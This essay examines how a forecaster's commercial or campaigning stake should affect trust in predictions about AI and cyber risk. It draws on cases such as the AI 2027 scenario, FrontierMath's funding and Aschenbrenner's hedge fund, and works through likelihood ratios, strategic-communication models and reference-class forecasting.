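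Some outsiders judged the scenario more favourably. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September. Forecasters at FutureSearch had adapted the authors' model in 2025 and concluded that superhuman programmers would take longer to arrive. A year later they found many of the scenario's predictions "scarily close" to reality and were revising their own forecasts. But the scenario's descriptions of companies and products can come true more easily than its numerical predictions. The authors admit that one description, of how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

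Second Thoughts was harsher. It objected that the 65% mostly reflects test scores and data centre construction, and that AI's "uplift", the amount by which it speeds up research, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. This objection is serious because the whole scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The authors had also reported that uplift was behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its early 2025 level.

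An outside grader can have the same stake as the forecaster. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* follows 53 of AI 2027's predictions and reports that the risks are arriving before the capabilities. Its author hopes the tracker will "create a sense of urgency" about safety.

### Dates that moved out and back

The authors have changed their own forecasts several times since the scenario appeared:

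| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | The scenario: automated programming, then superintelligence, in 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated programming in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated programming by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors) |

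From the start, the scenario's date was earlier than its authors' estimates. Kokotajlo wrote that their timelines were "longer than 2027 when we published", according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The gap may be innocent, because the most likely single year can come before the median, and Shane Legg's 2009 forecast had a similar gap. But most readers probably remembered the year in the title.

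Announcing later dates was unlikely to create alarm, and it brought the group some unflattering headlines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) began to move the dates earlier again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved them slightly earlier still. The big change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

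That conclusion rests mainly on an estimate by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7, which is roughly 2 to the power of 0.8. But METR said it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, which by the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 for AI alone.

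In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a figure of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. A measurement that unlikely could mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong, and the group mostly blamed the model, a conclusion that a campaigner's stake would favour. It published quickly, warned of possible errors, and called for an industry-wide pause in the same post. However, if the 1.7 is right, the group's previous forecast understated the speed of progress, whereas a campaigner's stake would favour overstating it.

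The AI Futures Project is a non-profit, and its *About Us* page invites donations. EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project* lists $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mostly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund gave 86% of its 2025 round to AI safety, and it would presumably give less if its advisers decided AI was harmless. So the group's funding depends on people believing AI is dangerous. It depends much less on when they expect the danger to arrive, since a danger in 2034 would also need work now, though a donor may give sooner if the danger is a year away.

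### Testers who need the companies' help

A testing group can have a stake in both alarming and reassuring results. Its donors usually worry about AI, so alarming results may bring in money. But it also needs access to AI companies' models, which a company can withdraw after an embarrassing report.

METR relies on donations from foundations and wealthy individuals, along with some government money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. That rule must cost it money, since many of those employees worry about AI and own valuable shares. The companies do give METR large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they charge for using a model. METR's policy is to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove.

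METR's independence has grown over time. It ran its early tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under confidentiality agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. METR asked people not to call those tests audits. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says that it also has to compete with the companies for researchers, so a tester may later want a job at the company whose model they are testing.

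METR ran a randomised trial of how AI coding tools from early 2025 affected experienced programmers working on open-source software, and found that tasks took longer when the programmers could use AI. A group that wanted to frighten donors would have had little reason to publish this, and an AI company would have had even less. Its publication is good evidence that METR reports inconvenient results, though the trial is too old to show much about today's tools.

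Companies that sell AI security, like other security vendors, stand to gain when people are alarmed about the risks. The clearest example is Safe Security, whose employees co-wrote the MIT paper on "AI-driven" ransomware.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath test and had a stake in the results. It commissioned 300 difficult problems and owned them. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the test in November 2024, but did not receive it until shortly before OpenAI unveiled its o3 model.

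OpenAI reported that o3 had scored about 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The problems were new and unpublished, which was supposed to guarantee that no model had seen them in training. But OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI did not explain this when it announced the partnership. An Epoch AI contractor then complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologised.

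The contract prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI in public. Many of the mathematicians never heard that an AI company was sponsoring the work, though Epoch AI concedes that it could have told them this.

There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Later models scored far higher, so AI was clearly getting better at this kind of mathematics. The arrangement still made o3's score harder to trust. Epoch AI was preparing 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, but it had not finished them when OpenAI announced the score, so outsiders had to rely on a promise from the company that benefited from a high score.

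Epoch AI has since promised to disclose sponsors and their access to data from the outset. OpenAI continued its sponsorship by paying Epoch AI to write harder problems, but readers now know about the funding.

### A fund built on a forecast

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting AGI by 2027. He then started a hedge fund of the same name to bet on the forecast. Goldman (2025) put its size at $1.5 billion in a profile for Fortune. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* that it had reached $45 billion by July 2026. The fund's largest private investment was in Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner was about to marry the chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

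An investor profits when other people believe the forecast and their buying raises the price, whether or not the forecast comes true. Unlike a commentator, an investor also loses money when prices fall. Aschenbrenner's fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own to buy shares in companies such as memory chip makers. At three borrowed dollars for each of its own, a 25% fall in the shares would wipe out the fund's capital. In July, memory chip shares fell by about 30% and banks demanded more collateral. The fund had to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at more than 10% below the market price.

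The fund lost 67% that month but was still up 80% for the year, so it had more than quintupled between January and June. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026) reports a gain of 88.5% for the year to September. Neither the rise nor the collapse is much evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2027, because the fund could go bankrupt even if the essay is right, and it could have sold everything in June at a huge profit even if AGI were fifty years away.

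The essay's individual predictions are a better test, and at least three people have graded them. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's major predictions to be on track, two open, two too early to grade and one clearly wrong. The wrong one was that freely available models would fade. *How did Leopold do* (2026) picked a different prediction as the clearest miss, that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026, when the best figure in March was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in July, so that forecast was nearly right if it covers the industry and wrong if it covers one company. Claude, which did most of the work for *How did Leopold do*, is made by Anthropic, a company in which Aschenbrenner had invested.

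Other investors publish longer records. The State of AI Report, a yearly review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The forecasts have no probabilities attached, so readers can't tell from these counts whether they were overconfident. But the misses, a third of the total, show that the report at least makes predictions that can be proved wrong, unlike most of the security vendors' lists.

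### Selling automation and expecting it late

People don't always forecast whatever helps their business. Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI with a colleague to found Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents and aims to automate all work. Predicting AGI very soon would have suited the company, but they expected full automation to take until 2045 or later, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, whose host disclosed that he had invested in Mechanize. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median of about 20 years for the full automation of remote work and noted that industry insiders usually expect much faster progress than outsiders do.

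Long timelines may have suited Mechanize better than they first appear to. If AI will soon be able to improve itself without human help, there is little point in building thousands of simulated workplaces by hand. A company that sells them does best if automation is certain to come but needs a great deal of training material first. The founders also doubted there would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds ever better AI, and this doubt makes automating the economy sound less dangerous. Their forecast therefore fits their commercial stake, but a critic could have said the same of a prediction of AGI by 2027. Their background is a more likely explanation, since they had worked on AI forecasts at Epoch AI before they had anything to sell.

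The long timelines did not put off buyers. *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026) relayed a report that Google was in talks in August 2026 over a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion, or over $40 million for each of the startup's 35 or so staff. In September, Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reported that Google had completed the hiring deal and that Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind.

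Erdil works there too, so his forecasts are a small example of what happens when a forecaster changes employer. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's latest median for full automation as 2040, about five years earlier than before. The new job might have influenced him, but so might the past year's progress. In 2026 Kokotajlo, who had no new employer, also moved his forecasts to earlier dates.

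The same debate produced forecasts that can be scored. On whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, Erdil gave a probability of about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. If it happens, Erdil's Brier score will be about 0.64 and Kokotajlo's below 0.25. If it doesn't, Erdil's will be about 0.04 and Kokotajlo's above 0.25. Despite his long timelines, Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any video game on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

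### What sceptics gain

Sceptics seldom have as much money at stake as AI companies, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who dismisses talk of extinction, has more than almost anyone. A researcher who has spent a career on a different approach to AI may lose grants and students if language models keep improving. Someone who has written a book calling AI overrated wants it to stay in print. These interests favour forecasts of slow progress, or at least make such forecasts hard to abandon.

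The accuracy of sceptical forecasts has varied by subject. Forecasters who expected AI to have no large effect on the wider economy by now have been right, but those who thought it was decades away from solving a Millennium Prize Problem were badly wrong. Neither forecast came from people who make a living from scepticism, so these results are better evidence about the sceptical view than about how a financial stake affects forecasts.

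In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers a reader who uses AI every day at work and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel partly agrees, although he expects superintelligence by 2030 and so gains little from the concession. He says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job, and that it is naive to think current systems could automate all office work.

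In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a position consistent with both halves of the sceptics' record. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will change more slowly, which will limit how quickly AI has an effect. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, so they too have a reputation to defend, but that reputation gave them little reason to call AI transformative.

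Their position is hard to test because it predicts fast progress and slow effects without giving dates for either. One test could be how long businesses take to use a new AI ability. If AI could do most of an accountant's work and accounting firms had replaced half their staff two years later, organisations would not have slowed its effects much.

### Insurers, who can lose either way

Insurers ought to be unusually good forecasters because they lose money whether they overestimate or underestimate a risk. An insurer that expects 2% of its customers to suffer a cyberattack costing $1 million has to charge each customer $20,000 plus expenses. If the true rate is 1%, a rival can offer the same cover for about half the price and take its customers. If the true rate is 4%, the insurer loses about $20,000 per customer.

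There is little public evidence that this makes insurers more accurate. Resilience was right that the internet outage would not happen in 2025, but Coalition's forecasts of new software flaws were too low two years running, and FIRST, which is not an insurer, reported a smaller error for one of its own forecasts. The insurers' forecasts were also publicity. Insurers make their real forecasts when they set prices, so a fair test would compare the claims an insurer expected at that point with the claims it later paid.

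Even a good result on that test would be weak evidence of how well insurers forecast catastrophes. Insurers can usually change their prices every year, so they only need to be right about the next twelve months, and they can exclude a risk they don't understand instead of estimating it. They also can't lose more than they own. A $20 billion disaster and a $2 trillion disaster would both bankrupt an insurer with $10 billion, so it has no financial reason to work out which is more likely.

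## How much to discount an interested forecast

When an insurer forecasts more cyberattacks, its commercial stake matters a great deal if people have to rely on its honesty and judgement. The stake matters much less if the insurer publishes the claims records behind the forecast, because anyone can add up the claims and get the same total.

### Someone's word and someone's argument

A commercial stake is a reason to check a figure, but rejecting an argument because of who makes it is a fallacy. The MIT paper on "AI-driven" ransomware had two authors who worked for a company that sells risk software. Checking showed that the paper's 80% figure was wrong because of bad counting, and it would have been just as wrong if a charity had published it.

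Most forecasts rest partly on evidence and partly on judgement that readers have to take on trust. When an AI company shows a graph of rising test scores and says the trend will last another three years, outsiders can check the scores but not the prediction. Only the company's judgement about the trend needs discounting for its commercial stake.

Checking the evidence is not enough when the forecaster has chosen which evidence to show. Every item may be true and easy to check, but readers still have to take the forecaster's word that the items are typical. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown.

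### What an alarm is worth

How much a statement should change our minds depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely someone is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new kind of attack will hit it within a year. About 10% of similar scares have come true, so it starts with a probability of 10%. A company that sells protection then warns that the attack is coming. It would give this warning 90% of the time if the attack were coming and, because warnings bring in customers, 60% of the time if it weren't.

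Out of 1,000 scares like this one, 100 are real, and the seller warns about 90 of them. It also warns about 540 of the 900 that aren't real. So 90 of its 630 warnings, or 14%, are right, and a warning should raise the hospital's estimate from 10% to 14%.

The same calculation works for other sources. The last column shows what the hospital should believe if the source could have warned and didn't:

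| Source | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Likelihood ratio of a warning | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller of protection | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% | 3% |
| Disinterested expert | 80% | 20% | 4 | 31% | 3% |
| Someone who would lose by warning | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% | 8% |

A statement against interest is the most persuasive warning here, because people who would lose by giving a warning hardly ever raise a false alarm. They also keep quiet about most real dangers, so the hospital can learn little from their silence.

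When a seller doesn't warn about a threat, that is as reassuring as when an expert doesn't. A company that warns about nearly everything must have a reason for leaving a threat out, so a vendor that tells customers not to worry about one deserves attention.

A seller's commercial stake can make its warning uninformative, but it can't normally turn the warning into evidence of safety. That would happen only if the seller were more likely to warn when the danger wasn't real than when it was.

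The percentages in the table are invented, and for most forecasters nobody has measured the real ones. The seller's rate of false alarms matters most. The warning would raise the estimate to only 10.5% if that rate were 85% instead of 60%, and to 25% if it were 30%. Finding out how often a forecaster has warned about things that didn't happen is therefore more useful than asking whether it is sincere. The starting estimate also matters. If only 1% of such scares came true, even the statement against interest would raise the estimate to just 6%.

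### Five companies with the same stake

Companies with the same stake tend to raise false alarms at the same time, so warnings from five sellers are usually weaker evidence than five independent warnings. If the companies' false alarms were independent, the hospital could multiply five ratios of 1.5 to get 7.6, which would raise its estimate from 10% to 46%.

Suppose customers are nervous in half of all years. In those years warnings are so good for sales that every company issues one, whether or not the danger is real. In the other years each company behaves like the disinterested expert, warning 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't. Averaged over all years, each company warns 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% when it isn't, the same rates as the seller in the table.

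All five companies will warn about a real danger 66% of the time, mostly because customers are nervous, and about a nonexistent one 50% of the time, almost always for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore a sign that customers are nervous that year. Because the first rate is only 1.3 times the second, the five warnings raise the hospital's estimate to 13%, slightly less than one warning did when the hospital knew nothing about the other companies.

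If four companies warned and the fifth stayed silent, the hospital would know that customers weren't nervous, and its estimate should rise to 88%. That number depends heavily on the assumption that no company ever stays silent in a nervous year. If each had a 2% chance of doing so, the estimate would be about 36%, though some disagreement would still make the warnings more believable.

A second warning adds more when it comes from someone with a different stake. If one seller and the disinterested expert both warn of the risk, and neither copied the other, the ratios multiply to 6 and the estimate rises to 40%. Five warnings from people with the same stake would raise it far less here.

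### Talk that nobody can check

Real forecasters can say whatever they like, unlike the seller in the example, who can only warn or stay silent. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such a speaker. In their model, one person knows something that another needs for a decision affecting both. The listener can't check the message, lying carries no penalty, and each knows what the other wants.

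In a simple version, the danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the vendor knows its true level. The customer wants to prepare for exactly that level, but the vendor wants the customer to prepare for 10 points more.

If the customer believed exact figures, the vendor would add 10 to each one, so exact figures are useless. The vendor can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 30. A customer who hears "low" prepares for 15, the middle of the lower range, and one who hears "high" prepares for 65. If the danger is exactly 30, the vendor wants the customer to prepare for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. If the danger is lower, "low" gets the vendor closer to what it wants, and if it is higher, "high" does, so the vendor has no reason to lie.

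The more the two sides' interests differ, the less the vendor can convey. A vendor that wanted only 2 extra points of preparation could credibly distinguish five levels of danger, but one that wanted 25 or more could convey no information at all. In this example, the alarming message is also the vaguer one, since "high" covers 70 points and "low" only 30.

According to *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, people in experiments revealed more of the truth, and their listeners relied on the messages more, than the theory predicts. Real customers may also not know how large the vendor's stake is. And a vendor usually expects to sell to the same customers again, so a lie can hurt it later.

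### Silence about facts that anyone could check

Milgrom studied the opposite case, in which a salesman can withhold facts but can't misstate them. If disclosing facts takes no money or effort and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer.

Suppose vendors have accuracy scores from 1 to 10, with each score equally common. If nobody published a score, customers would assume an average of 5.5, so vendors with 6 or more would gain by publishing. Customers would then assume that the silent vendors averaged 3, so vendors with 4 or 5 would publish too. This continues until only vendors with the lowest score stay silent, and customers can infer that any silent vendor has that score.

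This argument assumes customers know that the vendor has a score. Suppose half of all vendors never kept one, and customers can't tell which. Vendors with scores of 4 or less can now stay silent and pass for vendors that never kept score. The average score among silent vendors would be about 4.6, only a little below the overall average. Customers can remove this excuse by insisting, before they buy anything, that vendors keep score.

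*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes the two models as the extremes of a continuum. A chief executive's remark on a podcast is close to Crawford and Sobel's case, since nobody can check it yet and the executive loses little if it is wrong. A prospectus is closer to Milgrom's, because a false statement in it can lead to a lawsuit. The remark therefore warrants a larger discount than the prospectus, even when both come from the same company.

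### Correcting a forecaster from past errors

A track record makes it possible to estimate the discount, which the hospital had to guess. The best-studied case is the cost of public building projects. People who want a railway built have a stake in a low estimate, because it makes the government more likely to approve the railway. A 2002 study for the British Treasury found that 50 large public projects had cost an average of 38% more than expected.

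The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that planners think too much about the details of their own project and too little about how similar ones turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, applied their idea to public works as "reference-class forecasting". The planner collects similar finished projects, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and raises the new estimate to match. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, Flyvbjerg reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005.

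Britain had made it compulsory for large projects in 2003. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists how much to add to the estimated building cost:

| Type of project | Addition at the start | Target by the time the contract is signed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Unusual buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering, such as most roads | 44% | 3% |
| Unusual civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
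| Equipment and software development | 200% | 10% |

Officials start with the larger addition and reduce it as someone independent verifies that they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) applies the 66% addition to a £100 million project, bringing it to £166 million. The planners then spend £10 million on preventing a problem that would have cost £30 million. This cuts the addition from £66 million to £36 million, and the total, including the £10 million spent, falls to £146 million. Readers could treat interested forecasters the same way, starting with the full discount and reducing it as the forecasters provide evidence.

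The results look good. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) examined 39 large British transport projects approved after the change. They exceeded their estimates by 5% on average, and 62% stayed within budgets meant to give them a 50% chance of doing so. Park also examined 68 American projects that hadn't used the method, and only 53% of them stayed within budgets meant to give them a 70% chance.

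The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the improvement. The two figures come from separate studies, and Park left out cancelled projects. Park also counted only cost increases after a project was fully designed, whereas the Treasury's percentages apply to an earlier stage, when less is known.

The correction also removed the average error without making individual estimates reliable. Park's British projects ranged from 58% below their estimates to 176% above. A similar correction might stop a vendor's forecasts from being too high on average, but any single forecast could still be far off.

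This kind of correction works even if no one knows why the forecaster was wrong. If a vendor's forecasts have been 30% too high, readers can reduce the next one accordingly, whether the vendor was lying or just pessimistic. Flyvbjerg once doubted that the method would help much when planners deliberately misstate costs. Kahneman told Park that it would, as long as an independent agency did the checking.

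A forecaster's track record is also a better guide than a guess based on its motive. The insurer Coalition's forecasts of the number of new software flaws were too low, so lowering them because of its commercial stake would have made them less accurate.

### When the correction fails

The correction is unreliable when there are few past cases. If a forecaster's errors vary as much as those of Park's British projects, the average of three errors has a standard error of about 23 percentage points, so three forecasts that were 30% too high on average could easily be bad luck. *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, mentions fusion power plants. Nobody has built one, so planners have to use other new and complicated projects for comparison. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same problem, and people will disagree about which other disasters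 are similar enough.

A forecaster's bias can also change. The AI Futures Project found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in its scenario, so a reader might have stretched its twelve-month forecasts to about 18 months. By November 2026 the project thought AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. On that measure, stretching the forecasts would have made them less accurate.

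Correcting a forecast is hardest when the forecaster expects the correction. A sponsor who wants a £100 million budget and knows that officials will add 66% can submit an estimate of £60 million. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that warn of this. Similarly, vendors could double their forecasts if they knew that customers would halve them. Halving an honest vendor's forecast would then make it too low. Some advisers in the coin-jar experiment may have exaggerated because they expected their advice to be discounted.

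Basing the discount on each forecaster's own record, and updating it every year, makes inflating forecasts less attractive. A vendor that doubles its forecasts this year will face a larger discount next year. This doesn't deter someone who makes one dramatic forecast and no others.

Discounting a forecast too heavily can also lead to bad decisions. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydroelectric projects financed by the World Bank, in which reference-class forecasting would have stopped some loss-making projects but also some that were worth building. A government that discounted every warning from industry could similarly miss a real danger.

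### Arrangements that reward accuracy

Governments and customers can make exaggeration unprofitable instead of correcting for it afterwards, but the penalty has to be large compared with the stake. Small prizes that can keep an academic on a forecasting panel honest won't restrain a company with billions at stake. Suppose a vendor gains $1 million in sales for every 10 percentage points it adds to the probability of an attack. If it also has to pay $100 million times its Brier score, its most profitable exaggeration is 5 points. At $10 million times the score, it is 50 points, and at $10,000 times the score, the vendor does best to announce 100%.

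Registering forecasts in advance takes far fewer resources. The forecaster publishes a checkable forecast and can't change it later. Registration would have settled which version of the AI Futures Project's prediction about coding tasks counted. But a company could register many forecasts and advertise only the successes, so a register is useful only if it shows every forecast the company registers. A company that makes five independent forecasts, each with a 50% chance of coming true, has a 97% chance of at least one success.

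Someone other than the forecaster should decide whether the forecasts came true, using data the forecaster doesn't control. Otherwise the judge may be unable to settle some questions, as happened in the White Hat tournament. Tests on past data, such as Cyentia's, are a weaker substitute.

A bet makes both sides state exactly what they expect. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned that the world was running short of resources, bet the economist Julian Simon that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise over ten years. They fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576. But Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods, so the bet was a poor test of who was right about resources. The money was also trivial compared with the two men's reputations.

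People can even bet on the end of the world, if the sceptic pays first. Suppose a sceptic gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist promises to repay $200 in ten years if people are still around. This bet is effectively a loan, so accepting or refusing it reveals little about what the pessimist believes. An ordinary loan of $100 at 5% a year would cost about $163 to repay after ten years, and nobody would collect that either if the world had ended. A pessimist who can borrow at 5% should therefore refuse the bet, however likely they think a catastrophe is, while someone who badly needs cash might accept it without believing in the danger. The sceptic also has to trust the pessimist to pay.

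In a prediction market, many people bet on an event by trading contracts that pay out if it happens. A contract that pays $1 and costs 30 cents implies a chance of roughly 30%. The University of Iowa has run a small election market since 1988, and its organisers found that over five presidential elections its prices were closer to the result than the polls about three-quarters of the time. Other researchers corrected the polls for their usual errors and found that the corrected polls did better than the market.

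Prediction markets work less well for distant dangers. At 5% interest, a contract certain to pay $1 in ten years is worth only 61 cents today, so its price understates the probability unless traders earn interest on the money they stake. If a contract pays only when humans go extinct, nobody will be alive to collect. Few people trade contracts on obscure questions, and a company might find it cheaper to push up the price than to buy advertising.

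Access for outside testers helps in a different way, by letting others check a company's claims, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Anthropic's warning about Mythos. But testers can measure only what a model does now, and a company that can withdraw access has some influence over what they publish. A law that guaranteed both access and the right to publish would remove much of that influence.

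### How much precaution a doubtful warning justifies

Deciding how probable a danger is doesn't settle what to do about it. Suppose the attack in the earlier example would cost the hospital $20 million, and some precaution would halve the chance of it. The precaution is then worth half the probability multiplied by $20 million:

| What the hospital has heard | Probability of the attack | Most the precaution is worth |
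|---|---|---|
| The seller could have warned but didn't | 3% | $0.3 million |
| Nothing | 10% | $1 million |
| A warning from the seller | 14% | $1.4 million |
| A warning from the disinterested expert | 31% | $3.1 million |
| A warning against interest | 40% | $4 million |

If the precaution costs $200,000, the hospital should take it in every case and needn't decide whether to believe the seller. If it costs $2 million, the hospital should take it only when the probability is above 20%. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) calls a threshold like this a switching value, the value at which the best decision changes. The hospital then only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 20%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

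The hospital could also pay for a second opinion. On the seller's warning alone, the $2 million precaution isn't worth buying. There is a 29% chance that a disinterested expert would warn as well, which would raise the probability to 40% and make the precaution worth $2 million more than it costs. If the expert doesn't warn, the hospital doesn't buy the precaution. The expert's opinion is therefore worth up to 29% of $2 million, or about $570,000. If a $20 million loss would close the hospital, it has reason to pay more than these averages suggest for both the opinion and the precaution.

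The same arithmetic can justify spending a lot on precautions, even when the forecast is very doubtful, if the loss would be large enough. Suppose an AI company gives a 10% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and we discount this to 1%. A precaution that cut the chance from 1% to 0.9% would still be worth $1 billion. HM Treasury tells officials to give proportionate attention to rare, extreme outcomes because the usual ranges around an estimate often fail to capture them.

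But the company may have supplied not only the probability but also the size of the loss and the effectiveness of the precaution. If the 1%, the $1 trillion and the one-tenth are each twice the true figure, the precaution is worth $125 million instead of $1 billion. Discounting only the probability leaves the other two exaggerations in place. The history of the trillion-dollar cybercrime figures shows how unreliable estimates of loss can be.

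Human extinction would be so great a loss that almost any precaution against it would pass this test, so it is more useful to compare precautions by how much each would reduce the danger, whether it could be undone, and who would profit from it. A company's warning might be a good reason to pay for outside testing, which would also show whether parts of the warning were justified. It would be a weaker reason to adopt a rule that the company had proposed and that would cost its rivals more.
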